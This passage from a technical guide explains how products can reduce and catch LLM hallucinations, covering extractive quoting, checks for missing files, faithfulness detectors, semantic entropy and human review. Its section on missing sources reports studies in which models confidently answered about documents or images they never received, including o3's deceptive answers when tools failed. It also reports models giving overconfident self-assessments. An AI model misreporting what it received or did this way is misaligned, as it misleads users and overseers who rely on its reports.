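Citations help only if people check them. In the table's example of an error, the word "mostly" has no support, but the citation looks right because P3 does mention a clinic. People are more likely to notice the problem if the assistant shows the text of P3 beside the sentence instead of linking to the whole report. Some developers' interfaces make this easier. Onweller and colleagues mention that Anthropic's interface returns the exact position of the cited text. The program can then highlight a real passage, although the model's sentence may still go beyond it.

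With a fixed form, the model copies values from the source into named fields, and code checks them. If the model writes 48,300, the code can reject it because that number isn't in the report. Swapped figures would pass this check because both numbers are in the report. To catch them, the code can require the number and its year to appear in the same sentence of the report. It can then calculate the 16%. A field for limits on the figures also makes an omission easier to see, because the field would be empty.

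Having the model fill in a form works best for documents that all contain the same kinds of information, such as invoices and referral letters. Each field needs an option for "not stated" or "unreadable", or the model will have to enter something else. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach in an assistant that reads paper forms at a Japanese university hospital. Its instructions tell the model to record printed text, handwriting, checkboxes, seals and blank fields separately, and not to replace an unclear number or date with a plausible one.

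When a report is three sentences long, it is best to show the source with no summary. For a 40-page report, it is often better to copy the relevant passages.

### How a program copies passages word for word

In the copied-passages design, the model chooses what to show but doesn't write any of it. The program labels each sentence or paragraph and sends the labeled text to the model with the question. The model returns only a list of labels. The program then looks up those passages in its own copy of the document and shows them:

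```python
passages = {
    "P1": "Northgate library recorded 48,200 visits in 2025.",
    "P2": "In 2024 it recorded 41,600.",
    "P3": "The 2025 figure includes people who came only for "
          "a vaccination clinic in the building.",
}

reply = ["P1", "P2", "P3"]    # everything the model returns

if not all(label in passages for label in reply):
    print("Sorry, something went wrong. Please try again.")
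elif not reply:
    print("No passage in this report answers your question.")
else:
    for label in passages:    # keeps the original order
        if label in reply:
            print(passages[label])
```

If the model returns a label that doesn't exist, such as P7, the program rejects the reply. If the model returns an empty list, the program shows the reader a "nothing found" message. The reader never sees text the model wrote, so the model can't introduce an invented quotation or a changed number.

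Copying the source text would have prevented some of the errors in the legal study. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that a court had recognized users' full rights over digital content in the online game Second Life, but the court was only describing what the defendant, the game's owner, had announced. The original sentence begins "Linden announced", so a copy would have shown who made the claim. Copying wouldn't have helped with the overturned rule on vehicle searches, because the quotation would still have come from an outdated decision.

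The most serious remaining problem is a misleading selection. If the model returns only P1 and P2, every word is accurate, but the reader will probably conclude that the library has become much busier. If the model returns only P2, the reader can't tell what "it" refers to.

Hirsch and colleagues found that 3.8% of AI-Q's word-for-word extracts and 6.4% of MS-Agent's lost necessary context in this way. These rates are much lower than those for most of the text that the systems' models wrote themselves. But MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had errors in only 0.9% of sentences, so an extract isn't always safer than a summary. A good summary can include context that an extract leaves out.

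Several changes make a misleading selection less likely:

- The program can copy whole paragraphs instead of single sentences, which would keep P1, P2 and P3 together.
- Someone can link a qualification to the figure it limits, so that the program always shows P3 with P1.
- The page can mark the gaps between passages and link to the full document.

Many products also put a short answer from the model above the copied passages. This is convenient, but it brings back the risk of invented wording in the part people are most likely to read. A fixed sentence written by the developer, such as "The report has three passages about this," is a safer introduction.

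Copied passages can be awkward to read, and they can't answer a question that requires combining facts from different places. They suit subjects where the exact wording matters, such as refund rules, contract terms and instructions for taking a medicine.

### When the model never received the source

All of these designs require the model to have the document. If an upload fails or a web page requires a login, a model may write about the document anyway, as Claude may have done with the paper on poetry.

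OpenAI has tested this by removing the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. It reported in August 2025 that its o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks, including questions about missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. This training also helped when a web search tool returned only errors. In that test, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time, compared with 11% for GPT-5.

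The improvement on missing images didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gives a rate of about 34% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 answered 88.8% of the time when the prompt set strict output rules and 54% when the rules were looser. OpenAI explains that an instruction such as "Only output an integer" conflicts with admitting that the image is missing, and that the model followed the instruction. A product that requires a number in every form field could create the same conflict.

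Other companies' models have this problem too. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. For most models, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% when the researchers added the kind of instructions people often use in tests.

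Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. It diagnosed a disease more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. The diagnoses included melanoma and a severe type of heart attack. If a photograph of someone's skin failed to upload, an assistant could frighten a healthy person, and nothing in its reply would reveal the mistake.

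OpenAI's figures come from a test that resembles GPT-5's training, which may explain why GPT-5 did so well on it. Newer models may also do better than those in either study. But GPT-5.2's result shows that a later model can do worse than an earlier one, so a product shouldn't rely on the model to detect a missing file.

Before calling the model, the program can confirm that the file arrived, count the pages and measure how much text it extracted from each. If a 60-page contract yields only 200 characters, the file is probably a scan. The program can then send the pages to the model as images or ask for another copy. If it has nothing to send, it shouldn't call the model.

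The assistant should also show the user what it received. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay that names Claude as its author, calls this an "ingestion receipt". For example, the program might display "lease.pdf: text found on 58 of 60 pages, none on pages 12 and 13" above the summary. The program should write this message because the model might incorrectly state that it read the whole file. Showing the document's title as well lets users notice if they uploaded the wrong file, such as last year's lease.

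If the program cuts off the end of a long document to make it fit, the model may summarize the beginning as if it were the whole. The Japanese hospital's assistant avoids this by giving the model either the full text of an attachment or none of it. If the text is too long, the model can work through the file in parts. The hospital decided against using search to give the model only some of an attachment, because the model might then answer as if it had read the whole file. RAG is therefore better for finding a particular fact than for summarizing a whole document.

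The prompt should still give the model a way to refuse, because a file can pass the program's checks but be useless. A scan may produce thousands of meaningless characters, or a linked page may contain only a cookie notice. A form can include a status field with the options "complete", "partly readable" and "unreadable", and allow every other field to stay empty. If the model chooses "unreadable", the program can hide the other fields and ask the user for a better copy. The team should test this with blank pages, broken links and missing images, since GPT-5.2 often answered questions about missing images even when the output rules allowed it to refuse.

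## Checking results before people rely on them

Even when code does the arithmetic and source text supplies the facts, some errors will still reach the reply. A product can catch some of these by checking each reply before anyone sees it. Checks in ordinary code are the most reliable, but they work only for things that code can compare exactly. For everything else, a team can use a detector, compare several answers from the same model or ask a person to check, though all of these are sometimes wrong.

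### Exact checks

Suppose an assistant summarizes a supplier's invoice: "Harlow Timber charged $4,310 on 12 March for deliveries of $1,250, $1,480 and $1,670." A program can add up the deliveries, which come to $4,400, and reject the $4,310 total. It can also search the invoice for every number, name and date in the summary. If the invoice gives the date as 21 March, the search for "12 March" will fail and reveal a second mistake.

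The program needs rules for recognizing the same value in different forms, such as "$4,400" and "4400.00", or "21 March" and "21/03". Without them, it will reject many correct summaries. A calculated figure, such as a percentage increase, may not appear in the source, so the program has to recalculate it from the source's numbers.

Ordinary wording is harder to match. Bao and colleagues found that exact matching was of limited use when people labeled the summaries in FaithBench, because modern models paraphrase so much. Numbers, names and dates are worth matching because a faithful summary seldom changes them. But matching can't catch swapped figures, as in the library example.

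For citations, a program can look up each work in a library catalog or a database of court decisions. This would have caught many of the invented cases that lawyers filed, but it wouldn't catch a real source that doesn't support the claim. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, a review, describes a test in which ChatGPT 3.5 wrote 30 short medical papers. The model invented 47% of the references and misused another 46%, and only 7% were correct. If the invented references had been removed, most of the rest would still have been misleading. Newer models invent fewer references.

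### Detectors that compare a text with its source

An exact check can't determine whether "the drug may help" and "the drug helps" mean the same thing, so a product needs a detector for that. Some detectors are small models trained for this one job, such as Vectara's HHEM. Others are general language models prompted to act as a judge. Both kinds can rate a whole summary, or split it into claims and check each one for support.

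Recall is the share of bad summaries that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. A detector can have high recall and low precision, or the reverse.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of detector on four sets of human-labeled summaries. On average balanced accuracy, where random guessing would get 50%, the best general judge, GPT-4o, scored 77% and the open version of HHEM scored about 66%.

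Tamber and colleagues also tested FaithJudge, in which the judge is first given people's notes on other summaries of the same article. With OpenAI's o3-mini-high as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 bad summaries in FaithBench (81%) and 27 of 203 good ones (13%). In one of their examples, it caught a summary by the model Grok-3 that called the chemical paraxylene "carcinogenic" when the article said "reportedly carcinogenic", an error that checking numbers, names and dates would have missed.

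FaithJudge needs people's notes on the same article, so it suits tests on a fixed set of articles better than live products, where a newly uploaded document has none. It might still work as a live filter where many people ask about the same document, such as a staff handbook, because the team could label a few summaries once and reuse the notes. Adding more judges may not help, since a majority vote of four models had a balanced accuracy of 80% on FaithBench, while o3-mini-high alone had 84%.

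Tests found large differences between tasks. *LongNovel* (2026) covers long summaries of novels, and *Delulu* (2026) covers pieces of code. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) tested judges on a mental health chatbot's answers. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) had models write its author's biography and gave the judges a list of known false statements to look for.

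| Task | Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers in summaries of novels | GPT-5.2-chat | 83% | not given |
| Wrong times in summaries of novels | GPT-5.2-chat | 36% | not given |
| Hallucinations in code | several models | 72–94% | 93–99% for the best six |
| Hallucinations in mental health answers | GPT models | 9% | not given |
| Omissions in mental health answers | o3 | 100% | 19% |
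| Known false statements in biographies | Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 99% |

The best results came from narrow tasks. Gemini 3 Pro did well with Monperrus's list, but a judge using this method can't find errors that aren't on the list. A team could use the same method to check for mistakes its product has made before, such as quoting last year's refund limit.

The mental health study also shows why a team should ask a supplier for recall and precision instead of accuracy. One older detector in the study never flagged anything, but it was still 86% to 90% accurate because most of the answers contained no hallucination.

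### Asking the model several times

A detector needs a source to compare the answer with, and many questions come without one. An alternative is to ask the model the same question several times. If it is guessing, its answers will probably differ.

The difficulty is that answers can differ in wording but not in meaning. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, although a program that compares words will count them as two. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by measuring disagreement between meanings:

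1. The program asks the model the question several times (ten in most of their tests), with random drawing switched on.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model or a smaller program can judge.
3. It computes the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the answers are across the groups.

If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is the sum over all groups:

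semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

One of their examples is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The model sometimes gave the right answer, a mutation called KRAS G12C, and sometimes a different mutation, G12D. If six of ten answers were G12C and four were G12D, the entropy would be −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten matched, and 1.61 if they split evenly into five groups. The product can decline to answer when the entropy is above a limit the team has chosen.

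The researchers measured how well this works using AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer has higher entropy than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers.

The grouping step can cause false alarms. In one case the model answered "1 October 1998" on some attempts and "1998" on others, and the program counted these as a disagreement. The method also takes more computation for long texts. For biographies, the researchers split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. A biography with 20 claims would need at least 60 extra answers.

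### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy can't catch an error that the model makes every time. If all ten answers give the same wrong date, the entropy is zero and the answer looks safe. Farquhar and colleagues say their method detects only arbitrary errors, meaning those that change from one attempt to the next.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers to each question that a model had got wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the wrong answers varied, but 0.46 when they were all the same. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. This check may therefore catch fewer errors as models improve.

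Models often repeat the same error when many people share the mistaken belief, probably because they learned it from people. On a test of popular misconceptions, semantic entropy scored only 0.58, according to *The Confidence Manifold* (2026). *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some sets of questions, nearly half of the answers that a model repeated every time were wrong.

Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two open-weight models with reasoning on and off, and compared pairs of wrong answers to the same problem. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. The match rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons.

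Reasoning can still be a good choice, because it also cut the share of problems that the model got right less than half the time, from 37% to 14% on average. But when a reasoning model gives the same answer five times, those answers don't independently confirm each other.

Asking a different model is more informative than asking the same one again. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating one. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) makes a similar case for code, using an example in which one model wrote three different programs with the same mistake. A team can compare its model's answer with that of another developer's model and flag any disagreement. This will still miss mistakes that both models learned from the same kind of text.

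### How to read a flag

A team needs to know how common bad summaries are to judge how far to trust a detector's flags. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 summaries, 100 of which are bad, and a detector catches 70% of the bad ones but wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. It flags 70 bad summaries and 90 good ones, so fewer than half of its flags are right.

If the product holds back everything the detector flags, users see 840 summaries, of which 30 are bad. The error rate has fallen from 10% to 3.6%, which is a real improvement, but far from zero. The table changes one assumption at a time (all the figures are invented):

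| Situation | Flagged | Flags that are right | Bad summaries among those shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 160 | 44% | 30 of 840 (3.6%) |
| Only 20 summaries are bad | 112 | 13% | 6 of 888 (0.7%) |
| 300 summaries are bad | 280 | 75% | 90 of 720 (12.5%) |
| A stricter setting catches 90% of bad ones but flags 30% of good ones | 360 | 25% | 10 of 640 (1.6%) |

As the model makes fewer errors, a larger share of the detector's flags will be false alarms, even if the detector hasn't changed. Published precision figures are hard to use for the same reason. In the test by Tamber and colleagues, about 92% of FaithJudge's flags were right, excluding borderline cases, but that test had nearly twice as many bad summaries as good ones. If one summary in ten were bad, only about 40% of its flags would be right, assuming the same recall and false alarm rate.

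### What to do with a flagged summary

The simplest response is to have the model write the summary again. The program should give the model the sentence that the detector flagged, then run the detector on the new version. The texts behind flagged summaries are probably harder than average to summarize, so suppose that 30% of the 160 new summaries are bad and the detector works as well as before. About 115 will pass, of which 14 are bad. Users now see 955 summaries instead of 840, but the error rate rises from 3.6% to 4.6%. Repeating this until every summary passes would let through more and more errors that the detector misses, so one retry is probably enough.

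If the retry fails, the product can show the source or just the relevant passage instead. If the detector flagged only one sentence, the product can delete it, provided the rest still makes sense.

When there is no source to show, the assistant can say that it couldn't produce a reliable answer and suggest where to look.

The last option is to have a person check the summary, which makes sense when the user needs an answer and the source is too long to read. This option also takes the most time. At four minutes each, 160 summaries take 10 hours and 40 minutes, and more than half of them contain no errors. A reviewer who keeps finding false alarms may stop looking closely.

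### How often people accept wrong output

Human reviewers also miss errors, and experiments suggest that they can miss them often. In three experiments by Shaw and Nave, people solved reasoning puzzles with an AI's help. The 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73% of the time and overruled it 20% of the time, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Shaw and Nave found in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that people who trusted AI more were more likely to go along with it.

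In one experiment, some participants earned a 20-cent bonus and found out at once whether each answer was right. They rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, up from 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The experiment combined the bonus with the feedback, so we can't tell which helped.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered hard two-choice questions, discussed five of them with an assistant that was either consistently right or consistently wrong, and could then change their answers. The study separately varied whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%,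 so people had not learned which kind of assistant they had.

The researchers had instructed the assistants to argue for a particular answer, which most products don't do. But the result still matters for reviewers, who often never learn whether a summary they approved was wrong. Conversations also persuaded people much more than a plain statement of the assistant's answer did. Asking the assistant whether it is sure is therefore a poor check on its work, because it may defend a mistake convincingly.

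Training and expertise don't fully protect people from AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions had no errors.

AI advice can also discourage people from admitting doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this even when the advice was wrong and the researchers paid participants for accuracy. Nearly all the advice in that study was wrong by design, so the effect may differ for an assistant that is usually right. Still, a review form should have an "I can't tell" button that passes the item to someone else.

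### Explanations, expressed uncertainty and pauses

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the experiments and concludes that explanations alone can make people rely more on an answer whether it is right or wrong. Designers often add explanations in the hope that readers will spot wrong answers. Showing sources did make people less likely to rely on wrong answers. The paper suggests that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

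People can misjudge claims even when they have sources to check, though. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants checked claims with the help of retrieved passages, AI explanations or both. When they were wrong, their confidence still averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model's stated uncertainty can help if it matches how likely the answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a language model's answers and estimate the chance that each was correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

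The researchers then changed the wording to express low, medium or high confidence, depending on the model's internal probabilities. When the wording matched these probabilities, people's estimates became more realistic, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), but the finding is mostly about how people read, so it probably still holds.

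A product shouldn't judge how reliable an answer is by asking the model how sure it is. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy, and they expressed high confidence in 88% of their worst errors. Some models judge their own accuracy better than others. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* found that Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy on medical questions but fifth for how well its confidence matched its results. A team should check confidence labels on its own cases before showing them to anyone, because an "almost certain" label will mislead people if only 70% of the answers that carry it are right.

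There is less evidence for adding a pause or a question that makes people stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts on people checking an AI's writing plans and drafts. A prompt about the plan's assumptions gave the best results overall, while a "what if" prompt did worse than no prompt. Most differences in how often people missed errors were not statistically significant. In the 2023 study of claim checking, people who took longer were hardly more accurate, which suggests that a delay alone won't help much.

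### Why a warning on every answer doesn't help

Many assistants attach the same warning to every answer, as Excel's COPILOT function did. Such a warning can't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, because it appears equally often on both. This follows from the rule for updating odds:

odds of an error after a warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if wrong ÷ chance of a warning if right)

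A warning that appears on every answer doesn't change the odds of an error, because it is as likely to appear on a correct answer as on a wrong one. A detector that flags 70% of bad summaries and 10% of good ones is seven times as likely to flag a bad summary as a good one. If one summary in ten is bad, a flag raises the odds that a summary is bad from 1:9 to 7:9, or a 44% chance, which helps readers decide which summaries to check.

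A general warning may do little to make people check an AI assistant's answers. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a trial in which 186 medical students diagnosed three cases and then read advice, labeled as ChatGPT's, that argued for a different diagnosis. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

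The trial is weaker evidence than its title suggests. The students seldom followed the advice even without a warning, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. The result is also consistent with a fairly large effect in either direction. Because the researchers made every case ambiguous, the trial couldn't show whether the warning helped students reject bad advice in particular.

Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. One measure made people more skeptical of AI but didn't reduce the influence of specific false statements. More specific information looked more promising. In one experiment, people were better at finding errors when told where the AI tends to fail.

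A product can limit its warnings to cases where there is a specific reason for one. "The invoice doesn't contain the date 12 March" is far more useful than "AI can make mistakes".

### When human review works

Supporters of human review can fairly reply that participants in many of these experiments had a hard question and a confident answer, but no document to check the answer against. A reviewer who has the source, enough time and a specific thing to check is in a much better position to catch errors.

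There is some evidence that showing sources or making inconsistencies visible reduces reliance on wrong answers. Bao and colleagues gave their annotators a tool that highlighted the source sentences closest in meaning to a selected part of the summary. Even so, when the annotators worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, though it rose considerably after they discussed their differences. An ordinary reviewer with the same tool will probably miss some errors too.

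For the invoice, the review screen could show the summary's sentence beside the relevant line of the source, with the question "Is the date on the invoice 12 March?" This is easier to answer than "Is this summary accurate?" To catch omissions, the reviewer needs a checklist of items such as a patient's allergies and current medicines. A reviewer who has one hour for 160 flagged summaries has about 22 seconds for each, which is enough to check a date but not to read a contract.

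A team can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding summaries with known errors to their queue. If the reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate is that they catch 70% of such errors, and the true rate is probably between about 56% and 81%. Telling them afterward which errors they missed also gives them the feedback that helped people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

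The number of bad summaries that reach users depends on the reviewers' recall as well as the detector's. In the earlier example, the detector sends 70 bad summaries to review and misses 30. If reviewers correct 80% of the 70, then 14 get past them, and 44 of the 1,000 summaries that users see are bad. If they correct only half, 65 are bad. Even perfect reviewers would leave the 30 that the detector missed, so the team should also have them check a random sample of the summaries it passed.
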